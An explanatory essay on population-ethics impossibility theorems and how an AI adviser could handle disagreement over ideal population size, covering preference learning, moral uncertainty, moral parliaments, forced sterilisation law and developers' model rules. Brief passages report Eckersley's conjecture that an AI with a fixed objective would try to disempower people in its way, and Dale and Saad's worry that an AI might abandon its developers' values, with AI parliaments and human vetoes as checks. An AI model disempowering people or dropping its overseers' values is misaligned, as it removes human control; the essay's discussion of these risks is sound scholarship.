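Each of the four main positions avoids the contradiction by violating a condition. The total view violates the quality condition. The average view violates dominance addition because the average falls from 10 to 2 in the first step. A critical-level view with a level of 2.5 also violates dominance addition. The existing-people view violates egalitarian dominance when nobody in either population has been born yet, because it then ranks the two populations as equally good.

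### The six-condition theorem

Many philosophers doubt the claim that adding people with lives worth living can never make an outcome worse, so Arrhenius also proved a theorem that does not assume it. The table lists the theorem's six conditions and, for each one, an example of a formula that breaks it.

| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No repugnant conclusion | Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any with lives barely worth living | Total view |
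| No sadistic conclusion | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones | Average and critical-level views |
| No anti-egalitarian conclusion | An equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare | Sider's formula |
| Dominance | Of two populations of the same size, the one in which everyone is better off is better | Ranking all outcomes as equally good |
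| Addition | If it is bad to add people who are worse off than the rest, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still | No published formula known to Arrhenius |
| Minimal non-extreme priority | If enough people rise from barely good to excellent lives, this can make up for one person having a slightly bad life | Judging an outcome only by its worst-off person |

The philosopher Theodore Sider's formula ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, two people with welfare of 10 score 15, but one at 14 and one at 4 score 16, even though their average is 9. Sider rejected the formula because it favours inequality in this way.

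Mixing formulas does not solve the problem either. Suppose a score adds average welfare to a hundredth of total welfare, with the total measured in millions. Ten million people with a welfare of 10 each score 11, while two billion with a welfare of 1 each score 21, so the formula still implies the repugnant conclusion once the population is large enough. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, within a broad class of compromise formulas, any that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. Even a "moral parliament", in which delegates for rival theories vote, has the same problem if its votes produce a complete ranking.

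### Learning values from people

The theorem still applies if developers train a system on human choices instead of writing a formula. People compare pairs of outcomes, and the system learns to score outcomes so that the scores predict which one people prefer. These scores rank every outcome, and the theorem covers every complete ranking, however the system arrived at it.

Suppose equal numbers of people judge each of the four comparisons in the simple proof. In the first three, 90 per cent choose the outcome the condition favours, and in the quality comparison 60 per cent do. No set of scores can agree with all four majorities. Scores fitted by a standard statistical method would contradict the 60 per cent majority and rank a hundred million people at 3 above ten million at 10. Which moral judgements the scores contradict would also depend on how often the developers asked each question.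 If they collected twenty times as many answers to the quality comparison as to each of the others, the same method would produce scores that contradict the other three majorities instead.

Eckersley still thinks learning from people may be a sensible way to design a system, but he worries that pooling the preferences of people alive now may commit the system to something like a person-affecting view, because nobody can ask future people what they want. Whatever the system learns, it must either break one of the conditions or express uncertainty about them.

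### Leaving some outcomes unranked

A partial ordering can express uncertainty by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. Existing methods usually assume that people who cannot choose between two options either lack information or find the options about equally good. Eckersley thinks that people are sometimes torn between aims that cannot be traded off against each other.

A system that avoids the contradiction by leaving comparisons open must leave at least two of the four open. Suppose it accepts the first three steps of the proof but leaves ten million people at 10 unranked against a hundred million at 3. The three steps already imply that the hundred million are better, which violates the quality condition. The same thing happens whichever single comparison the system leaves open, because the other three imply a ranking of its two outcomes. Each comparison in this proof comes from a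 different condition, so at least two conditions remain uncertain.

With a critical range from 0 to 4, leaving two pairs of populations unranked can be enough to avoid the conflict between the conditions. At a critical level of 0, the original population of ten million people at 10 scores 100 million, the mixed population from the first step scores 200 million, and a hundred million people at 3 score 300 million. At a critical level of 4, the scores are 60 million, −200 million and −100 million. The original population ranks last at level 0 and first at level 4, so it is unranked against both of the others. Inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance still hold at every level in the range. Eckersley says that a theory of Broome's with a vague neutral level appears to work this way.

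A partial ordering, which can leave some populations unranked, does not satisfy all four conditions. It contradicts neither dominance addition nor the quality condition, but it does not give the definite answer that the quality condition requires. Leaving the pair unranked does fully satisfy dominance addition if that condition requires only that the original population is not better, as Arrhenius usually states it. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, also proves a theorem with five conditions that holds even if some populations cannot be ranked.

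Arrhenius's proof of the six-condition theorem requires a complete ranking of populations, but he doubts that treating some populations as incomparable is a good way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If welfare is all that matters, and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why a population with excellent lives should be incomparable to one with lives barely worth living. Incomparability would be easier to understand if other values such as liberty mattered too, but we can set these aside by comparing populations that are equal in every other respect.

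### Putting probabilities on the conditions

A system can also express uncertainty with probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. This assumes that a correct ranking exists but nobody knows it. Whatever that ranking is, it breaks at least one of the four conditions. The four probabilities of failure must therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one condition has a 25 per cent or greater chance of failing. Eckersley proves that this minimum is 1/*n* for a cycle of *n* comparisons.

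If the system is equally confident in all four conditions, it can be at most 75 per cent confident in each. If it is 97 per cent confident in three of them, it can be at most 9 per cent confident in the fourth. A language model asked about the comparisons one at a time might report 90 per cent confidence in each of the four conditions, but those figures could not describe its confidence in any consistent ranking.

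### What to do with an unranked pair

A ranking with gaps does not always determine what a system should do. Eckersley suggests that the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for an option that is clearly better, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal, though some will work in particular settings.

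If a program cannot decide whether to expand childcare, the existing policy continues, which is itself a choice and may mean that fewer children are born. Treating unranked options as equally good causes a different problem. With a critical range from 0 to 2.5, the imaginary country's Plan B beats Plan A, but Plan C is unranked against both. A program that treated unranked plans as equal could swap B for C and later C for A, ending with a plan it ranks below its original one. To avoid this, the program, or any person it asks to decide, would need to keep track of having given up B.

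Probabilities allow more flexible rules. A system could choose the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. The right margin depends on the stakes, and the theorem does not determine it.

Eckersley also expects uncertainty about objectives to make powerful systems less dangerous. He conjectures that a system with a fixed, open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower people who might get in its way, while a system uncertain about its objective will do so only if those people threaten a wide range of possible objectives. He offers no proof of either conjecture. The second seems doubtful because a system uncertain whether to maximise total or average welfare could still conclude that controlling more resources would help with both.

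### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that a contradiction among several of our firmest moral convictions would not show that all our moral judgements are untrustworthy, as some philosophers fear it would. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, somebody who says of each ticket that it will lose is almost always right, even though the statements can't all be true. The comparison is less reassuring for a theorem with four conditions, since somebody who accepts all four is wrong about at least one. Moberger's more useful argument here is that one condition may be less compelling than the rest and depend on different considerations, so we can reject it without losing confidence in the others.

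The quality condition is an obvious candidate for giving up. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers. They agreed that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research on population ethics, and that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. The signatories include Torbjörn Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, and Ng, who designed a formula to avoid it.

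The statement does not endorse the total view, and the academics who wrote it agreed for different reasons. But if a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion, the total view satisfies every other condition in the table. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these disputed conclusions into a high-stakes system while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. A statement by 29 academics does not remove that uncertainty or amount to political agreement. His objection also applies, to a lesser extent, to a partial ordering, because somebody has to choose which comparisons the system leaves open.

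### Rejecting trade-offs with suffering

Knutsson (2024) rejects a different premise, minimal non-extreme priority, which says that gains to people with good lives can make up for somebody else's bad life. Four of the six theorems in Arrhenius's longer work rely on a similar condition. If a million people's welfare rose from 1 to 10 while one other person's fell from 1 to −1, Knutsson would count the change as a loss. He favours the philosopher Clark Wolf's approach, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties.

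This does not avoid the simplest theorem, because nobody in that theorem has a bad life. Its populations all contain equally little misery, so the other principles would have to rank them, and the contradiction would return. Knutsson avoids the contradiction by denying that welfare can be positive. On his view, the best possible population is an empty one. He accepts this, but many people will find it harder to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

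Someone could instead reject inequality aversion. Thomas observes that the condition is appealing partly because we assume that tiny steps, each worth perhaps a gram of chocolate, connect the worst lives to the best. If excellent lives contain something that no number of small improvements to other lives could match, then raising people from 1 to 2 might never make up for lowering others from 11 to 2. But a defender of this view has to say where on the scale the crucial difference lies, and any answer looks arbitrary when the steps are so small.

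### Weakening the axioms

Sakamoto looked for rankings that avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions by relaxing more technical requirements. He built one from a capped total and a kind of geometric mean. It gives up the requirement that large enough gains to everyone else can make up for adding one life at zero. He built another that keeps this requirement but gives up continuity, roughly the requirement that tiny changes in welfare should not have drastic effects. This second ranking compares bad lives first, so adding one person at −0.01 to a happy world makes it worse, however much everyone else gains. Sakamoto considers both rankings unacceptable.

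He also describes a problem for any fixed critical level. If the level is 2.5, one person at 2.5 is better than a billion people at 2.4, because the single life scores zero and each of the others scores slightly below zero. Raising the level makes this result worse, since the billion lives just below it are then very good.

Another approach relies on what is better for particular people. Economists usually accept the weak Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) extends it to cases where one person exists in only one of the two outcomes and so cannot compare them. An outcome is then better if it is better for everyone else. The next table applies his proof to three imaginary people, with a dash for someone who never exists.

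| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each outcome is better than the next for two people, and the third person exists in only one of the two outcomes. But by the same rule, Outcome 6 is better than Outcome 1, so every outcome is worse than some other. The pattern also works with a thousand people, with each outcome better than the next for 999 of them. The proof does not assume that every pair can be ranked, so even someone who accepts a partial ordering must reject the rule to avoid this result.

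### Rankings that depend on who is judging

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, deny that Arrhenius's theorem applies to the kind of ranking they propose. They want society to base an AI's objective on how people react to whole scenarios, perhaps experienced in virtual reality, that include how each outcome comes about. Most people today would prefer a small population with excellent lives to a vast one with poor lives. But people who already belonged to the vast population might find that preference repugnant, because shrinking to the small one could involve mass death or even genocide.

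The genocide example is a good reason to care about how a society gets from one population to another. But Arrhenius's conditions already set this aside by holding everything except welfare and numbers equal. A side constraint against killing would also rule out the genocide. Making the ranking depend on people's states of mind does not remove the conflict either. At any moment, the judges' reactions either rank all the populations in the proof, which breaks a condition, or leave some unranked.

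Aliman and Kester also want a changing society to keep updating the objective, which could make the conflict harder to notice. Ten million people at a welfare level of 10 might welcome ninety million newcomers at 1 because their own level would rise to 11. The enlarged society might then vote to share everything equally at 2, and later be pleased to reach 3. Each generation would have approved the change it faced, but the first might have refused if it had known the final result.

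## How an adviser can handle disagreement about population

In the imaginary country, Plan B ranks first or second under all four formulas, while Plan C ranks first under one and last under three. These ranks seem a good reason to recommend Plan B, but they do not show how far apart the plans are. On the total view, Plan B falls 65 million units of welfare short of Plan C. Ranks also depend on which plans officials choose to list. If officials had left out Plan B, Plan A would have come first or second under every formula and looked like the natural compromise.

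### Weighing theories by probability

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares several ways of choosing under moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is correct. The simplest is to follow the theory that seems most likely. An adviser that was 30 per cent confident in the total view, and less confident in each of the others, would then recommend Plan C, even though it was 70 per cent confident in views that rank Plan C last.

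Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The adviser multiplies a plan's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. A theory with a low probability can therefore determine the recommendation if the plans differ much more in value under that theory than under the others. Cyclists reason this way when they lock a bicycle that probably nobody would steal, because losing it would be much worse than taking the time to lock it.

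Suppose the adviser considers only the total view and the existing-people view. A gain to a living person has the same value under both, so their scores are in the same unit. If the total view has probability *p*, a plan's expected score is the welfare of present people plus *p* times the welfare of newcomers. This is Dasgupta's sum with *p* replacing his reduced weight for newcomers, so Plan C again comes first when *p* is above 35 per cent.

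That threshold falls quickly as Plan C adds more people. With 600 million newcomers instead of 60 million, all at a welfare of 3, Plan C would beat Plan B once the total view had a probability of 2 per cent. With six billion, 0.2 per cent would be enough.

Greaves and Ord show that in several important kinds of choice, if the total view has any probability above zero, it decides the matter once the population is large enough. This is because the loss from a larger population stays below some limit on the average view and the simple person-affecting views, while the gain on the total view keeps growing.

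In one of their examples, present people can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, the expected gain is about a tenth of one generation's welfare, and the loss is a thousandth. On the total view, the net gain is therefore about 99 times the loss, so the sacrifice is worthwhile even for someone who thinks a person-affecting view is nearly a hundred times as likely to be right.

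Critical-level views can still counterbalance the total view in large populations, since their stakes also grow with population. Greaves and Ord explain that an adviser unsure between several critical levels should act as if the level were their average, weighted by probability, with the total view counted as a level of zero. In the imaginary country, Plan B becomes better than Plan C when the level rises above 1.3, so an adviser unsure between the total view and a level of 2.5 would choose Plan B if it thought the level of 2.5 was more than 52 per cent likely to be right. But even this adviser would prefer some enormous population with lives just above the averaged level to a smaller one with much better lives.

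Many people will see this as a reason to reject the method. Greaves and Ord partly sympathise, but they find the result easier to accept than the repugnant conclusion itself, because it reflects how much would be lost if the total view were true. That is a fair point about a small sacrifice to prevent extinction, but it is less persuasive for Plan C, which would leave every present inhabitant 3.5 points worse off than Plan B. A government would find it hard to justify that loss to its citizens by appealing to a theory it thought 98 per cent likely to be false.

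### Comparing one theory's units with another's

The average and total views share no natural unit. Plan C scores 3.29 on the average view and 230 million on the total view, and neither view determines how many millions of total welfare a point of average welfare is worth. An adviser equally confident in both views should choose Plan C if it sets a point at 10 million, because ten million people are alive now. It should choose Plan B if it sets a point at 20 million, the population under Plan B. Greaves and Ord give a similar example with imaginary populations of 4 and 16 people, in which changing the scale of the average view reverses the result.

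An adviser can give every theory equal weight by rescaling each theory's scores so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Plan | Total | Average | Critical level 2.5 | Existing people | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.53 |

Plan B wins easily if all four views are equally likely. Plan C comes out ahead only if the total view has a probability of at least about 66 per cent, with the other three views sharing the rest equally. This prevents a theory from winning only because its numbers are large.

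The drawback is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the adviser is equally confident in the total view and the existing-people view. With four plans, Plan B scores 0.69 and Plan C 0.50. Then add a fifth plan, under which the present inhabitants all live at −10 and nobody is born. This widens both scales, and Plan C moves narrowly ahead, at 0.895 to 0.888. An official who wanted Plan C could therefore get the adviser to favour it by adding a terrible alternative.

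### Moral parliaments

Instead of adding up scores, an adviser can use a moral parliament, in which delegates for different theories vote or bargain. With one delegate for each formula, Plan B would beat every other plan by three votes to one.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose building such a parliament out of AI systems. They designed it for a problem other than population. A powerful AI might meet an argument that evolution shaped human values without regard to moral truth, and then abandon the values its developers relied on. They would give power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks instead of to a single system, and let the group act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably not mislead them all, so the most likely mistake would be to do nothing, which people could correct later.

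Dale and Saad give the example of three copies of a language model, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. A test might ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and the group would act only if all three agreed. Dale and Saad also suggest that humans could veto decisions, and that developers could train another AI to invent arguments that mislead the parliament, so that they could fix its weaknesses first.

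If the imaginary country's parliament required unanimity, it would choose no plan. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach suits only cases where waiting is safer than acting. In population policy, a delay of a few months does little harm, but a delay of a generation can permanently change a country's size.

The number of seats matters as much as the voting rule. The designers could add two delegates, one for the harm-only view and one for the view that counts only people who will exist under every plan. If each plan added different people, both new delegates would vote with the existing-people delegate, and Plans B and D would tie at three votes each. The delegates also need to disagree in the way real people do. Shi and Haupt's imitation philosophers were too alike, so three copies of one model might share a mistake that three people would not. Dale and Saad suggest varying the models'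 design and training data as well as their instructions.

### Whose views count and how to combine them

An adviser could instead leave the moral question to the public. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers would still have to make moral choices, because society has no single view for an AI to discover. They must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, since any process it used would already have answers built in. Baum compares this to women gaining the vote, which in countries such as the United States began with a decision by male voters.

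Deciding whose views count is especially hard here because the plan chosen determines who will exist. A referendum would include only adults among the present ten million. They would have the best lives under Plan D, although many might also care about later generations. Baum warns that an AI guided only by people alive today could do extreme injustice to those who come later. But an official who voted on behalf of Plan C's sixty million newcomers would be assuming that people who may never exist already have a claim.

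The wording of a survey question can also affect the result. Respondents will probably favour Plan D if they are asked which plan would be best for their family, but may not if they are asked which would be best for everyone who will ever live there.

The method of combining views could then determine which plan is chosen. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank the plans D, B, A, C, another 35 per cent rank them C, B, A, D, and 25 per cent rank them A, B, D, C. Plan D wins if only first choices count, and it also wins a run-off against Plan C. Yet 60 per cent of voters prefer Plan B to Plan D, and larger majorities prefer Plan B to Plan A and to Plan C.

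A public decision still has value despite these problems, because voters can remove a legislature that chooses badly but not the company that trained an adviser. The adviser should report how each formula ranks the plans and which assumptions would change the ranking. If it relies on a partial ordering, it can also leave some plans unranked, such as Plans B and C. This is more useful than refusing to compare any plans, and it avoids inventing a winner.

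### Training a model on disputed answers

Developers may not be able to train a model to give such advice. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical work on aligning AI with human values is based on a scenario with one person and one AI, whereas people in real societies hold many conflicting views.

Suppose developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and 60 per cent prefer an answer recommending Plan C to one recommending Plan B. A model that learns to give the more popular answer will recommend Plan C almost every time, and its advice will leave out the view of the other 40 per cent. Training a model to imitate experts has a similar problem. Dale and Saad point out that experts disagree about evolutionary arguments in ethics, so there is no uncontroversial set of answers to copy. The same is true of population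 ethics.

The objection is strong against training a model to give verdicts, but weaker against training it to describe a dispute. People who disagree about Plans B and C can still agree on whether an answer explains both positions accurately. But someone must decide which positions to include, and a view that nobody involved in the training holds may never appear. Dale and Saad suggest training AI systems to ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. An adviser already needs a minister's approval, so the remaining danger is that the minister gives it without thinking.

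### Limits on the means

A ban on forced sterilisation should stay outside all these calculations. A large enough majority could overrule it if it were only one delegate's opinion, and a large enough population could outweigh it if it were given a score. Reproductive rights law already provides much of the wording for a ban.

At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments adopted a programme of action on population and development. It recognises the right of couples and individuals to decide how many children to have and when, without discrimination, coercion or violence. Under the programme, governments may have population goals but should not impose them on family planning providers as quotas for recruiting clients, a practice that had done great damage in India. The programme is a political commitment, not a treaty that courts can enforce.

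The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, goes further by making enforced sterilisation a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The definition covers permanent loss of fertility without medical justification or genuine consent, so it excludes forced use of a temporary contraceptive and probably Romania's abortion ban. The statute also prohibits "forced pregnancy", but defines it narrowly and does not affect national laws on pregnancy. An adviser that ruled out only international crimes would therefore permit a good deal of coercion.

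The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has applied these ideas to individual women. In *Caso I.V. vs. Bolivia* (2016), it held Bolivia responsible for violating several rights, including the right to found a family, of a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. Its next sterilisation case concerned a state programme.

Peru's government ran that programme from 1996 to 2000, under President Alberto Fujimori. It sterilised more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men, according to the court's official summary, *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2026). Many were poor or Indigenous, and often they had not given valid consent. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which helped bring the case, counts more than 272,000 operations on women from 1996 to 2001. Its *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru* reports that the consent records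 for 59 per cent of these were missing or incomplete.

In June 1997 Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three daughters in the Piura region, went to a health post for dental treatment. Health workers then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have her tubes tied. On 1 July she signed a form, and two days later staff operated on her in a health post that lacked the equipment and medicines for an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died on 22 July.

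The court decided that her signature was not consent. Staff had pressed her to agree without properly explaining the risks or the alternatives, and the form did not meet the programme's own standards. The court also found that officials had received incentives for recruiting women, and that the policy came from the highest levels of the state. It ordered Peru to pursue the investigation into her death, apologise publicly and introduce rules on informed consent. The judgment is dated November 2025, and the court released it in March 2026.

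In October 2026, however, prosecutors in Peru closed an investigation into the forced sterilisation of 4,172 women. They relied on a 2024 law that applies time limits to crimes against humanity committed before July 2002, as Amnesty International USA's *Peru* (2026) explains. Yet the prosecutors had themselves concluded that the sterilisations had all the elements of a crime against humanity, according to CEJIL's *Más de 4.000 víctimas impugnarán decisión de Fiscalía de archivar investigación* (2026), a statement by lawyers in the Ramos case.

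*Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (Jara, 2026) reports that victims have begun legal action in Peru and abroad to reverse the closure. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has also asked Peru to reverse it and continue the investigations, according to *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (Eljuri, 4 December 2026). Even a clear legal constraint can go almost thirty years without leading to a single conviction.

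### Payments to poor people

Ramos's case shows that the law can treat pressure as coercion even when nobody uses physical force. It does not follow that every payment is coercive. The bonus Enke proposed for a vasectomy was worth up to 2.6 years' average income, or $104,000 in a country where the average is $40,000 a year. A man with savings could turn that down, but one whose children are hungry might accept an operation he would regret for the rest of his life.

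Defenders of such payments can reply that banning them takes an option away from poor people without making them any less poor. This argument works well for small payments that cover travel or lost wages. It is weaker for large payments for an operation that may be impossible to reverse, because the person's urgent need may pass within months. According to Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial* (2025), the hearing in the Ramos case centred on a similar difficulty, how to judge one woman's consent within a wider system of coercion.

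An adviser can ask what happens to a person who refuses. Someone who turns down a bonus is no worse off, but someone threatened with losing food aid or a place in a housing queue must either comply or lose it. The adviser should also ask whether recruiters earn money for each operation, which would give them a reason to hide the risks. The Cairo programme encourages governments to rely mainly on education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and disincentives. A cautious adviser could accept payments for expenses but advise against large rewards for sterilisation, commissions for recruiters and any loss of existing benefits.

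### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules that bear on such advice. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude should hold back in this way where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Anthropic also asks Claude to stay uncertain between moral theories instead of adopting one as a fixed framework.

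The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructed models to take an objective point of view by default. Models were to describe the significant positions fairly, give the best arguments for each, and pay more attention to those with more support and evidence. They were not to steer users towards an agenda of their own.

Both sets of rules suit a question about ideal population size, but neither gives a formula for answering it. "Significant" positions could mean those that philosophers defend or those that voters hold, and the two groups may differ sharply about the total view. The rules are firmer about extreme harm. The late-2025 Model Spec rules out helping with crimes against humanity, which under the Rome Statute include systematic forced sterilisation. Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions does not mention sterilisation, so Claude would have to rely on its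 broader judgement about harm to refuse a request for help with it. Neither company's published rules specify when a payment becomes too large.

### A sample answer

Suppose the imaginary country's ministry asks an AI adviser for the ideal population size. A good answer might read:

> No size is best on every reasonable view, because people disagree about whether creating a good life makes the world better. Parliament should decide how much weight to give to creating good lives. Plan C (70 million people) produces the most welfare in total. Plan B (20 million) comes first if a new life counts as a gain only when its welfare is above 2.5. Plan A (15 million) has the highest average welfare, and Plan D (12 million) does the most for people alive now. If parliament wants a compromise between these views, Plan B is the best candidate, since it comes second on the other three measures. Plan C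 comes last on the other three. It also loses its lead in total welfare if the level at which life becomes worth living is more than 1.3 points higher than your statisticians assumed. Whichever size parliament prefers, the government should not sterilise anyone or end a pregnancy without free and informed consent, restrict contraception or abortion to raise the birth rate, set quotas for clinics, or withdraw services from people who refuse. It can help people have the number of children they want.

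In the answer, the adviser states exactly what the disagreement is about, so that parliament can debate it. The first paragraph leaves out the number the ministry asked for, because a single figure would hide a moral choice, as Song Jian's target of 700 million did.

The second paragraph lists the plans from largest to smallest, so the order doesn't reflect the adviser's preference. It describes each view in ordinary words, because few ministers will know what a critical level is. The ministry should also receive the full table of scores, since ranks alone don't show how far a compromise would score below the best plan on each view.

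The recommendation of Plan B depends on parliament wanting a compromise, since a parliament that firmly accepted the total view would have no reason to choose it. The warning about Plan C concerns a measurement error that would change the result even for a convinced totalist, so it is not one-sided, though it may look that way. An adviser to a real country would also have to state the uncertainty in the forecasts, which is absent in this imaginary case.

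The limits on the methods a government may use apply whatever population size parliament chooses, because a majority can vote for coercion. The adviser takes no position on whether abortion should be legal in general, which is a separate dispute about women and fetuses, but does hold that a birth target is not a reason to restrict it.

The last sentence is not neutral either. Free contraception may lead to fewer births, which a totalist could count as a loss. The adviser includes the sentence because free contraception helps people alive now and leaves the decision about children to them. A minister who disagrees can see which sentence to reject.
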